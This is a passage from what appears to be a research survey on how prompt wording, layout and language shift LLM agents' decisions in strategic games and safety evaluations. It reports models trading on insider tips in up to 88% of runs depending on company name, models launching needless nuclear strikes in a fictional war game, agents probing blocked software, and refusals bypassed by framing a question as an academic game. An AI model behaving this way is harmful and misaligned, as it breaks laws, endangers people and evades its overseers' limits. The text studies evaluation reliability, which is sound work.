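The agents' habits also showed no sign of depending on verbs such as "talk" and "read". When Wang and colleagues replaced these verbs with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA, the share of conversation in the disease game rose from 31% to 52%. They ran this check only seven times per game, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

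### Several descriptions of one role

Framing studies are hard to interpret when the descriptions also change the agents' motives. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a group of citizens in an environmental policy game. They report that, with the payoffs held fixed, seven formulations of the personas produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes per scenario.

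Their appendix describes five variants of the original persona text, and only two seem meant to keep its content. One rewords the descriptions, and the other replaces role names with near-synonyms, such as "Business Leader" for "Industrialist". A third variant removes the motives, and a fourth turns the roles into extreme stereotypes, including an uncompromising activist. The last adds an instruction to maximise the numerical payoff and use the persona only for style, which an agent ought to respond to. The published average pools all the variants, so it can't show how much of the variety comes from wording.

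The study's main comparison has a similar problem. In twelve scenarios, the payoffs favoured pollution, so the stable outcome was for nobody to take environmental action. With the payoff table visible, Qwen2.5-32B agents reached that outcome in none of 60 runs with personas and in 54 of 60 without them. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that identity overrides incentives. But the agents without personas were also told to base their choice on the payoff information, so the two conditions differed in both persona and instructions.

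The other 41 scenarios also make it doubtful that agents without personas simply followed the payoffs. In those scenarios, coordinated environmental action was stable, but removing the personas lowered Qwen2.5-32B's rate of reaching a stable outcome from 75% to 17%. Agents that could work out the stable outcome from the table should have done better.

### Is a story noise or information?

One side of this dispute holds that a story should make no difference once the prompt has stated every payoff. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, who take this view, want a strategic agent to respond to the incentives whether the text describes a business meeting or a compromise between friends. The practical worry is manipulation. If a purchasing agent accepts worse terms whenever the seller calls the deal a compromise between friends, sellers will soon learn to describe every deal that way.

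A payoff table leaves out information that a sensible player would want, and the story may supply some of it, such as what the other player is likely to do. Suppose that in a Stag Hunt, cooperating earns 4 points if the other player also cooperates and nothing otherwise, while defecting always earns 2. Cooperating gives the higher expected score if the other player is more than 50% likely to cooperate. A player could reasonably think a friend is more likely than that to cooperate and a business rival less likely, so the story would change the best choice even for someone who cares only about points.

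That argument doesn't work for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always earns more. The story can justify cooperation there only by changing what the agent values. Suppose the agent counts each of the other player's points as worth w of its own, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperation is better if w > 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperation is better if w > 1/4. An agent that gives a friend's points more than two thirds of the weight of its own should therefore cooperate whatever the other player does. Many people would consider that a reasonable way to treat a friend.

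The main question is whether the instructions have already settled what the agent should value. All three framings by Ye and colleagues include an instruction to maximise the agent's own points, so w is zero. But their game lasts ten rounds, so a story can still affect what an agent expects from its opponent. When the text described defection as exploitation, pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated more and earned 0.42 more points per round. Both agents had read the same story, so if they expected more cooperation, they were correct, and responding to the story was right given the goal in their instructions.

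Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that stories are noise. They tested whether the habits each story encouraged correlated with success. In the computer game, reading did (a correlation of about 0.34). In the disease game, more conversation correlated with less success in two of the three models, as did more testing in the theft story. They conclude that the agents followed stereotypes rather than strategy.

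The evidence for harm is weaker than that conclusion suggests. GPT-4o's correlation of −0.29 between conversations and success accounts for only about 8% of the variation in success, and agents may have talked more because they were already stuck. The outbreak story also made it reasonable to expect that interviews would help, and an agent couldn't know in advance that this game wouldn't reward them.

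The evidence is firmer from sessions in which GPT-4o was explicitly ordered to devote at least 60% of its actions to one type. The share of actions of that type still varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories. Some of this gap may arise because agents could consult each source only once per stage, so stories with fewer characters left less room for conversation. The rest is hard to defend as a use of information, since the order had already specified what the agent should do.

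Ye and colleagues resolve the question separately for each claim. They call a change *context-relevant* if human studies or social theory give it a meaningful counterpart in the modelled situation. Game framing has such a counterpart, so its effect limits the conditions under which a claim about cooperation holds, whereas the persona's format has none, so its effect counts against the claim. The rule is sensible for simulations of people but takes judgement to apply. In the social-network simulation, for example, they classify how often agents become active as irrelevant, although how often people post is a real feature of social networks.

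### A comparison with people

Human studies can show how much sensitivity to wording to expect from a model. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which people cooperated at different rates in the same Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market. A model that ignored the name would therefore be a poor stand-in for those people, as would one that reacted to it too strongly. Researchers can detect an overreaction only by comparing the model with a human baseline.

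A *nudge* is a change in how someone presents a choice, such as marking one option as the default, that leaves every option open. In June, Cherep (2026) reported in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* that models were far more responsive to nudges than people were. Cues that shifted human choices slightly had larger effects on the models, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Recent reasoning models came closer to human levels in some configurations, but they did so inconsistently and required considerable computation.

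*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version with older models, describes the task in detail. The player sees a table of baskets containing different numbers of prizes. The table shows the prizes' values but hides their numbers, and revealing a cell usually deducts 2 points. The player reveals as many cells as it likes and then picks a basket. In half the games of one experiment, it could first accept a default basket, which was always the one with the most prizes.

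Without the default, people earned about 161 points and GPT-4o about 163. With it, people earned 175, while GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku all earned exactly 179.54. The four models most likely scored the same because they accepted the default every time and bought no information.

Accepting the default was also close to the best possible policy, since optimal play without the nudge earned about 184 points. So reacting to the nudge more strongly than people do isn't necessarily a mistake. But the same habit would hurt a user if someone chose the default for another purpose, such as selling the most expensive option.

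Several of the other nudges change content. One reveals a cell for free, and another lowers the points needed to reveal some cells from 3 to 1. A player should respond to both changes, so only the size of the response can be evidence of a problem. The default label comes closest of the study's nudges to a pure change of presentation, but even it gave useful information about the baskets.

### Checking that the content matches

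The most direct way to keep content constant is to store each statement once and insert the same text into every version of the prompt. Panossian (2026) did this in a randomised trial, reported in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 each turned short psychological theories into small programs. One format joined a theory's statements into conditional prose, and the other arranged the same statements under labels such as HOLD FIXED and INTERVENE. Within each of 16 pairs of prompt sets, a public source of random bits decided which set received which format.

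Panossian predicted that the labelled format would make the two models' programs behave more alike. After 320 calls, the trial did not support this, and only 19 of 108 preregistered checks passed. One measure tested whether programs built from the same theory were recognisable as a match. Its score stayed between 0.47 and 0.52, which is about chance and below the 0.80 required for support. The programs did agree more closely when two inputs changed together, but this improvement was only about a tenth as large under the trial's other method of analysis.

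This is good evidence against a large, general benefit from the labelled format. It doesn't show that the format had no effect on either model, because it could have changed the programs each model wrote without making the two models more similar. The trial also measured programs, not agents' choices. The labels, capitals, bullets and layout all changed together, so the trial could not have shown which of them caused an effect, even a clear one.

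Using the same statements in both briefings controls the passages but not the words around them. These *wrapper labels*, such as "Goal", "Style" or HOLD FIXED, can affect how a reader uses a passage. Testing them requires a separate control that changes only the label. In Ye and colleagues' table, for example, a researcher could replace the four labels with "Item 1" to "Item 4". If GPT-5.2's cooperation then fell to its level with the bullets, the labels' meaning would be the likely cause of the difference. If it stayed high, the table layout or heading would be the more likely cause.

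Another check is to recover the content from each finished prompt. For a game history, a program can convert the table, the prose and the JSON back into lists of moves and points and compare each list with the stored record. For a persona, people who have each seen only one version can write down its instructions and say which matters most. If readers of the table rank payoff first and readers of the bullets rank all four equally, the versions differ in content, even if their wording is similar.

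Wang and colleagues tested a rewrite that might well fail this check. In a persona that prefers learning through "conversation", they replaced such words with phrases like "dialogic sense-making", which they regard as preserving the psychological content. GPT-4o's extra tendency to talk, compared with other personas in the same story, shrank by more than half in all three games. But many people would also struggle to get "talk to someone first" from the new description, so the rewrite may have lost part of the instruction.

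The check should include a reader other than the model under test. When models in the Tower of Hanoi mistook −1 for a disk, a program could still have recovered the full position from the matrix. The content was equivalent, and the models' difficulty reading it was part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

Even when two prompts pass, a researcher who changes several things at once can't tell which change altered the behaviour. As printed in Ye and colleagues' appendix, the standard description names the Prisoner's Dilemma and lists the two actions with hyphens, while the version about exploitation does neither. The name could lead a model to draw on what it has learned about the game, including the textbook argument for defection. GPT-5.2's extra cooperation under the exploitation framing might come from the moral language, the missing name or the missing hyphens.

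Making one edit at a time would separate these causes, unless the edits interact. For example, a hyphen might matter only when the prompt names the game. Testing all four combinations of two edits shows whether they interact, but each further edit doubles the number of combinations, so researchers have to decide which differences are worth separating.

A byte-level check can catch unintended edits. After filling in the templates, a program compares the prompts character by character, exactly as it will send them to the model. It flags every difference outside the planned edit, such as an extra space, a changed quotation mark or a missing hyphen. The check is reliable and takes little effort, but someone still has to decide whether the differences change the meaning.

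### Translations

Byte-level checks are little help with translations, which share almost no text with the original. Back-translation, in which a second translator translates the text back into the original language, can confirm that the payoffs and rules stayed the same. It is less reliable for tone. A German translator might render "defect" as "nicht kooperieren" (not cooperate) or as "verraten" (betray), and the second translator could translate either one back as "defect".

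*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* ran its game in five languages and treats the translations as different stimuli, not equivalent renderings. This is the safer assumption because, if a model cooperates less in one language, the difference may come from the language, from what the model learned from texts in it, or from one translator's choice of words. Testing several independent translations into the same language would help separate these causes. If cooperation varies as much among those translations as it does between languages, the researcher has no evidence that the language itself matters.

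## Whether the effect reaches recent models and safety tests

Researchers use experiments similar to the Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether a model will break the law or start a war, and the results can influence whether somebody deploys it. If rewording a scenario changes how often a model misbehaves, the model could pass one laboratory's test and fail another's.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether this problem will fade as models improve, as some people expect. Rewording the prompt has changed rates of harmful conduct by tens of percentage points in some models, including some from 2026, while other models made the same choice under every version of the prompt.

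### Insider trading in 36 versions

The Aithos Foundation, which studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, tested this with a scenario that Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues published in 2024. A model acts as a trading agent for a company close to bankruptcy. It receives a tip about an unannounced merger and a reminder that management would disapprove of insider trading. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the model trades on the tip.

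Aithos' *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* tested 36 new versions of a scenario, grouped into nine kinds of change. Some versions replaced the name of the agent, manager, company or stock. Others changed the punctuation, formatting or sentences, sometimes with small changes to the numbers, and some rewrote the whole scenario. Seven models played each version 300 times at a temperature of 0.7.

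GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 4 Sonnet always refused to trade on the tip, but Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 235B traded on it at least some of the time. Three of those four had a violation rate of 0% under one version of the prompt and between 70% and 88% under another. Changing the overall wording generally had a larger effect than changing the formatting.

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. With 300 runs, the standard error is at most about 3 percentage points. If all 36 versions had the same true rate, the highest and lowest measured rates would typically differ by about 12 points.

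The versions may not all have had the same content. In the one rewrite that Aithos quotes, the tip comes from "a contact" instead of "a reliable source", and the stock "should jump significantly" instead of "will skyrocket". Both changes make the tip less tempting. The agent's name also changes from Alpha to Gekko, which a language model could easily associate with the corrupt trader of that name in the film *Wall Street*. Some of the effect of the full rewrites may therefore come from changes in content.

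Changing the company name is a cleaner test because it leaves the facts of the case unchanged. Llama 3.3 traded illegally in 43.0% of runs when the company was called "Meridian Partners", 53.0% with "Granite Capital", 77.3% with "WhiteStone Inc" and 88.3% with "Phoenix Asset Management". A tester who used only the first name would have reported about half the violation rate of one who used only the last.

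All four models also broke the law more often in the original scenario than they did on average in the altered versions. Aithos suggests that the original contains subtle cues that the rewrites removed, or that the models learned the scenario from its publication. A third possibility is that researchers who design a test for misconduct may keep the wording that produces it, in which case well-known scenarios would tend to overstate how often models misbehave. But this would explain the result only if wording chosen for one model also increased misconduct in others, and the format effects that Sclar and colleagues measured transferred poorly between models.

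The study is a blog post and has not been peer reviewed. Aithos published its results and code but shares the altered scenarios only on request, to keep them out of training data. That precaution is reasonable, but it makes it harder to check whether the 36 versions are equivalent.

### What a rate of zero shows

If a model commits no violations in 300 runs, its true rate is probably below about 1%. The refusals by GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 4 Sonnet are therefore good evidence that rewording doesn't change the verdict on these models in this scenario, but much weaker evidence that wording has no influence on them.

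Suppose a model's internal score for refusing is 10 points higher than its score for trading, and a new wording cuts that lead to 8. At a temperature of 1, the violation rate rises from 0.005% to 0.03%, and a test with 300 runs will probably record no violations with either wording. If the two scores had started equal, the same 2-point shift would have raised the rate from 50% to 88%. A model can therefore look insensitive to wording in a scenario where its choice is clear and be very sensitive in another where the choice is closer.

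GPT-5.2's sensitivity to prompt changes probably depends on the test. Its cooperation fell by 75 points when Ye and colleagues replaced a prose persona with bullets. The four model families in that experiment reacted very differently from one another. But in a test about nuclear weapons, described below, GPT-5.2 chose the same action in at least 93% of runs in every language and scenario.

### An agent with no assigned task

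Safety tests also examine what agents do with vague instructions. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed agents in folders of realistic public-service records, such as a college's course catalogue or a city's budget proposals, and gave them prompts like "Do what you want." Most agents read the records and produced nothing.

In a pilot study, the researchers tried four rewordings of the prompt on two small models, with ten runs for each combination of model, wording and scenario. In the education scenario, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another, though both rewordings only told the agent in different words that it could do as it liked.

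Ten runs are enough to show that those two rewordings differ. If their true rates were the same, a result of 0 out of 10 for one and 10 out of 10 for the other would occur about once in 90,000 experiments, so it would be surprising even if this pair were the most extreme of many compared. But ten runs give only a rough estimate of the gap. The true rates could be as high as 31% for the first and as low as 69% for the second. The difference between 60% and 100% could plausibly be due to chance.

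Another result in the same study probably doesn't show an effect of wording, although it appears to. In the governance scenario, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a file or set itself a task in 53% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% and 100% with two rewordings. But when Kozachek and Srivastava later repeated the original prompt with the same fifteen random seeds, the rate was 100%, as large a change as any rewording had produced.

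Wording had less effect on the kind of output. Every file that Llama-3.1-8B wrote in the pilot was boilerplate, whatever the wording, while Qwen2.5-7B never wrote boilerplate. The researchers also counted "boundary probing", which mostly meant reasoning about software that the environment blocked. In an empty folder, rewording the prompt lowered one model's count from 2.7–3.7 turns per run to almost none. The main study found 60% less probing when the folder contained records, but the researchers accept that this figure holds only for the exact prompts they used.

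The researchers' university used the test to choose a model for advising applicants. It picked Mistral-Small-2603 partly because that model almost never probed boundaries and never contradicted the records. The rewording pilot didn't include this model, so whether its probing rate would stay low under a different prompt is unknown.

### Crisis simulations from 2024

Early studies of military decisions found less sensitivity, though they tested it in different ways. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of a model governed rival nations for 14 simulated days. The agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and the researchers weighted the chosen actions by severity to calculate an escalation score.

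GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 were tested with the original prompt and seven variations of it. None of the variations significantly changed any model's average score, and the trends over time mostly held. But GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent or nuclear actions when the prompt gave the nations no goals.

This is weak evidence about wording, because most of the variations changed the content. One removed the agents' ability to send messages, another threatened them with permanent shutdown after a nuclear attack, and a third told them no human lives were at stake. A sensible agent might behave differently after any of these changes. The test also had only ten simulations per variation. Judging by the spread of the original results, it could reliably detect only changes of roughly a fifth of GPT-3.5's score, a third of GPT-4's or half of Claude 2.0's.

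Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) ran a cleaner test of wording in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They wrote three equivalent versions of each bullet point in a briefing on a US–China crisis over Taiwan, and combined them at random into twenty prompts. Each model wrote one recommendation per prompt at temperature zero. The researchers then scored how much the recommendations differed in meaning.

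For three OpenAI models, rewording caused about as much variation as repeating an identical prompt at temperature 0.2, and for GPT-4 it caused less. Repeating the prompt at temperature 1.0 caused far more variation in every model. Measuring rewording against ordinary randomness is useful, but the score compares whole texts. Two long recommendations could be similar in most respects and still disagree on whether to open fire, so a small average difference doesn't rule out a change in the decision that matters most.

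### One nuclear decision in four languages

Early differences in a long simulation can grow as agents react to each other, which makes the effect of a prompt hard to isolate. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, avoided this by writing the first nine rounds of a conflict in advance and asking the model for a single decision in the tenth.

The model advises Alpha, a fictional nation competing with Beta for a resource. Each side picks a pressure level from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch a nuclear attack). Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so launching eliminates Beta and wins the game with no risk of retaliation. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics. In the three scenarios, Alpha is losing (10% of the resource to Beta's 55%), tied (30% each) or winning (55% to 10%).

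When Alpha is already winning, it doesn't need to launch. It can guarantee victory by choosing level 8, because a side takes resources only by choosing a higher level than its opponent, and Beta can't go above 8.

Nine models made this decision in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times for each combination of language and scenario. The table shows how often they launched in English and then in Japanese:

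| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% → 0% | 33% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% → 97% | 88% → 97% | 79% → 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
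| Qwen3-Max | 100% → 93% | 100% → 87% | 100% → 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% → 93% | 83% → 93% | 100% → 87% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would fail a test of whether it would launch a needless nuclear strike if the test were in English, but pass if it were in Japanese. GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3 answered nearly the same way in both languages, but they chose to launch, so consistency across versions of a prompt doesn't show that a model is safe.

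Touchent concludes that language matters only for models that already hesitate in English. Most of the table fits that conclusion, but Gemini Flash 3 also hesitated in English, and Japanese didn't make it more cautious. Other languages sometimes increased launches. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of English runs and in every French and Portuguese run.

Because Claude Opus 4.6 made the only translation into each language, its choice of words might have caused some of these differences. A second experiment with Sonnet 4.6 reduces that problem by adding an instruction about which language to reason in. The launch rates when Alpha was winning were:

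| Prompt | No added instruction | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 0% | 80% | 7% |

In the top row, the prompt is in English throughout, so translation can't explain why launches fell from 93% when the model was told to reason in English to 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. This is good evidence that the language of reasoning matters. But the instruction itself had about as large an effect. With no instruction about language, the model launched 40% of the time, and telling it to reason in English raised that to 93%, although it would presumably have reasoned in English anyway. An evaluator who compared only the ordinary English prompt with the one asking for reasoning in Japanese would have seen almost no change, from 40% to 37%.

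It is also unclear why Japanese made the models more cautious. Sonnet 4.6 used moral language more often in Japanese, and in English it launched in 1 of the 13 runs with moral language and 11 of the 17 without. Touchent doesn't claim that the moral language caused the restraint. The reply format put the action before the explanation, so the model may have chosen first and justified the choice afterwards.

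The models' responses also depended on framing. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine answered when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A test that used the direct question might have recorded a safe refusal from the same model that launched in 93% of English runs when the two sides were level.

### Choices that survived rewording

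Other recent studies found more stable choices. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models which of two things they would attend to first, such as an unframed watercolour in the rain or a healthy dog already wearing a waterproof coat. The researchers paraphrased the prompts, discarded any paraphrase that either of two judges rejected, and gave the remaining 262 to four models, four times each. They found no statistically reliable change in how often any model put the living subject first.

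The screening makes this better evidence about wording than studies whose rewrites also alter the facts. But the results are averages over many prompts, so opposite shifts could cancel out. The researchers also say their result doesn't extend to every possible rewording.

*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether instructions that make programming agents reason more, such as a request to consider several approaches, still do so when paraphrased. Each of the three kinds of instruction increased reasoning in all four of its paraphrases, on all three models, while control text of the same length had almost no effect. However, the size of the increase depended on the wording. The concise request for several approaches tripled the amount of reasoning, and the verbose version multiplied it by 6.7.

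An experimenter who tested only one of these phrasings would have correctly identified the direction of the effect but could have misjudged its size by a factor of two.

### Larger and newer models

Sensitivity may decline in newer models because a more capable model should be better at recognising that two texts mean the same thing, and because developers can train it on many different phrasings. But a more capable model can also pick up subtler cues, such as a trader's name borrowed from a film.

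Studies disagree on whether larger models are less sensitive to prompts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity fell steadily as models in the same series got larger, and that models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive than their base versions. But *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation of performance across prompts rose slightly with size, from 0.133 for Llama-2-chat with 7 billion parameters to 0.156 with 70 billion. The larger model performed better on average, but its best and worst prompts were still 45 percentage points apart.

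*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also found that larger models tended to be more sensitive. It tested models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction. It measured how often paraphrasing the instruction changed which attempt scored higher. These three studies used different tasks and measures of sensitivity, so their disagreement may have little to do with size.

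In *Brittlebench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open-weight models when the researchers altered words or added context, though padding had little effect. This shows that a recent commercial model can still be sensitive to prompt changes, but it doesn't show whether the model is less sensitive than its predecessors.

Comparing separate safety studies doesn't help much either. Claude 4 Sonnet refused insider trading under all 36 versions, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its nuclear decision when the language changed. These results don't show that Claude became more sensitive, because both the scenarios and the changes to the prompt differed.

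### More reasoning before the answer

Many recent models can write out reasoning before they answer, and users can often set the level of effort. Comparing effort settings on one model is cleaner than comparing model generations, because the underlying model stays the same.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 pairs of logic problems that presented the same relations in equivalent ways. With problems of size 1,024, the model was almost always correct at medium and high effort, but at low effort its answers were correct and consistent in only 78% of pairs. At twice that size, even at high effort, it solved 94% of the original versions but only 65% of the equivalent ones.

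More reasoning helps less when a question has no single right answer. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) asked systems to recommend brands and measured the overlap between the lists they gave for paraphrases of the same request, where 1 means identical lists and 0 means no brand in common. With purely cosmetic paraphrases, the overlap for one small model was 0.288 at low reasoning effort, and raising the effort changed it by no more than 0.05. The study attributes this to the lack of a single correct recommendation. The same probably applies to cooperation in a game, though the study didn't test that.

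Reasoning can even strengthen the influence of wording. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* swapped the payoffs of the two actions in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so that two players who both chose "defect" got the short sentences normally given for cooperating. If GPT-4o had responded only to the payoffs, it should have switched from its usual "cooperate" to "defect". When the prompt used the words "cooperate" and "defect" but didn't name the game, GPT-4o chose "defect" in 70% of first rounds without written reasoning and only 35% with it. In its reasoning, it identified the game as the Prisoner's Dilemma and wrongly applied facts about the usual version.

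With neutral labels X and Y and losses in dollars, reasoning instead raised the share of correct switches from 70% to 100%. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, and chance could just about explain the gap between 70% and 35%. GPT-4o is also an older model that the researchers asked to think step by step, so these results may not hold for models trained to reason.

Results for newer models are inconsistent too. In the study of robot scoring, turning on reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

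These comparisons are too few and too different from one another to establish a trend. None of them tests the same reworded safety scenario on successive generations of a model, or on one model at several levels of reasoning effort. The newest models named in them are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both developers have since released newer ones. It is therefore still unknown whether the choices of the most capable models of late 2026 are less sensitive to prompt layout and wording.

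## Measuring a shift in the action distribution

Studies of recent models are hard to compare partly because each measures sensitivity differently. For example, one reports violation rates and another reports the overlap between lists of recommendations. A few standard measures would help, provided researchers also report how much each one varies when the prompt stays the same.

### Sampling actions or reading probabilities

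The simplest way to estimate an action distribution is to send one prompt many times and count the actions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* did this with a two-player guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and the pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Alice can switch on a light, whose meaning they have never agreed on, or spend 5 points to remove the wall between them so that Bob can see the animal. The researchers froze the game at one player's turn and sent each model the same prompt 100 times.

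Sampling works with any model and includes whatever reasoning the model writes before it acts. Each call should start a new conversation so no answer can influence another.

If the software exposes token probabilities, a tester can calculate the distribution directly. For each legal action a, the tester adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens to get ℓ(a), then divides by the total for all legal actions:

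P(a) = exp(ℓ(a)) / Σ_b exp(ℓ(b))

Reading action probabilities directly from the model removes the sampling error, but the action must come first in the reply, which leaves the model no room to reason beforehand. The guessing-game study had to switch reasoning off, and the models played markedly worse. With reasoning, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the wall in over 95% of samples when Alice saw a dog. The probabilities therefore described agents that behaved differently from the ones the researchers had sampled.

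Dividing by the total also hides how often the model would write something other than a legal action. Suppose that with a table, the model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.20, and the first word of an explanation 0.50. With prose, it gives A 0.57 and B 0.38. The formula returns 60% for A in both cases, although half the replies to the table would start with an explanation. A tester should also report the combined probability of the legal actions.

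Some software returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) read the probabilities of the action letters A and B in four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. In 0.6% of readings, one of the letters was not among the 20 tokens returned, so they knew only a range for P(A). They used the value in that range closest to 50% to avoid overstating how strongly the model favored one action.

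### Replaying one history under both renderings

By round 5 of a repeated game, agents that read tables and agents that read prose may have different game histories, so comparing their moves mixes the effect of the format with the effect of the history.

To separate them, a tester can record some games, stop each one before a chosen round, and render the history up to that point both ways. The model chooses an action under each rendering, but the program carries out neither action.

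The study by Lorè and colleagues is a good model for this method, although it varied messages between players rather than renderings. Agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games, in some cases exchanging a one-sentence, non-binding message before each round. The researchers then took 38,400 decisions from the games with messages and rescored each under seven versions of the prompt that differed only in the latest message. One version deleted that message. Another replaced it with irrelevant statements such as "The sky is blue", and a third presented the same statements as a message from the other player.

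Lorè and colleagues calculated how likely an agent was to change its action from one round to the next. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the irrelevant statements lowered this probability by 7.4 percentage points compared with no message, but raised it by 8.2 points when the prompt attributed them to the other player. The history and the statements were identical, so the attribution caused the 15.6-point difference. Attribution is part of a prompt's content, but a tester could measure the effect of layout in the same way, by replacing a paragraph with a table. The researchers say they did not test how the presentation of the history affected the agents.

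Replaying fixed histories measures the immediate effect of a message, while full games measure the total effect of messages, and the two can differ widely. Messages lowered Granite 3.3 8B's rate of switching by 73.5 points over whole games, but deleting the latest message in the replay changed it by less than one point. The replayed histories came from games with messages, so they already contained the effects of earlier ones, and most of the effect on Granite probably built up over several rounds. A tester should therefore replay fixed histories first, then run full games and let them diverge, to measure both effects.

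To compare renderings, the program should store the moves and points instead of the old prompts. It can then render the whole history again under each rendering, so that no earlier turn keeps the wrong layout. It should also use histories from games played under both renderings, because agents reading prose may rarely reach the situations that agents reading tables do.

### Five measures of the difference

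Suppose a tester replays one decision 100 times with each rendering. The model chooses action A 62 times with the table and 41 times with the prose. Let p be the action distribution with the table and q the action distribution with the prose.

The *signed shift* is the change in the probability of one action:

Δ = p(A) − q(A) = 0.62 − 0.41 = 21 percentage points

The signed change in cooperation rate is the easiest of the five measures to interpret and the only one that shows the direction of the shift. But opposite shifts cancel when averaged over several histories. If the table layout raises cooperation by 20 points after a friendly round and lowers it by 20 after a betrayal, the average is zero, even though the layout has a large effect in both situations.

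*Total variation distance* covers any number of actions:

TV = ½ Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|

Total variation distance is the smallest share of choices that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. With two actions, it equals the size of the signed shift, so here it is 0.21. It treats all actions as equally different, so in a crisis simulation, moving a fifth of the choices from trade talks to a blockade gives the same distance as moving them to a nuclear strike. When actions are ordered by severity, a tester should also report the change in average severity.

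*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

D = ½ Σ_a p(a) log₂(p(a)/m(a)) + ½ Σ_a q(a) log₂(q(a)/m(a))

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much information one observed action gives, on average, about which of the two renderings the agent read. It is 0 when the action distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no action in common. In the example, it is about 0.032 bits.

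The divergence gives extra weight to changes near 0% and 100%. A rise from 0% to 5% counts as 0.025 bits, about fourteen times as much as a rise from 47.5% to 52.5%. This weighting suits a safety test, where a change from no violations to some may matter most, but it is harder to justify for cooperation rates.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues turn the divergence into a robustness score for payoff-equivalent prompts:

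R = 1 − D_max / log 2

D_max is the largest divergence between any two prompts, and log 2 is its highest possible value. When D is in bits, log 2 equals 1, so the example scores 0.968. That looks close to perfect, although the rendering changed the choice rate by 21 points. A drop from 69% to 31% would still score 0.89. Because the score depends on the largest divergence, adding prompts can lower it but never raise it, so scores from different numbers of prompts aren't comparable.

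*Paired agreement* is the share of matched calls, one under each rendering, that lead to the same action. If the calls are independent, the example gives

p(A)q(A) + p(B)q(B) = 0.62 × 0.41 + 0.38 × 0.59 = 48%

A reader might take 48% as a sign of severe sensitivity. But two calls with the identical table prompt would agree only 53% of the time. An identity that Lorè and colleagues applied to consecutive rounds shows why. With p and q now standing for the two probabilities of A, the probability of disagreement is

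(p − q)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = 0.044 + 0.236 + 0.242 = 0.522

Only the first term, 4.4 percentage points, comes from the difference between the renderings. The rest is ordinary randomness, so a figure for agreement between renderings means little unless it is compared with the agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt.

All five measures can also miss patterns over time when a tester calculates them from the pooled moves of whole games. Without messages, Qwen agents in one of the games chose A in 50.1% of rounds but switched action after 99.8% of rounds, alternating almost perfectly between A and B. A rendering that made them choose between A and B at random with equal probability would leave the pooled rates unchanged. Replaying fixed histories would reveal the change, because the probability of A just after an A would rise from almost zero to about half.

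### Robust because it ignores the game

An agent that answers A to every prompt gets a perfect score of 1. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their own results nearly provide an example.

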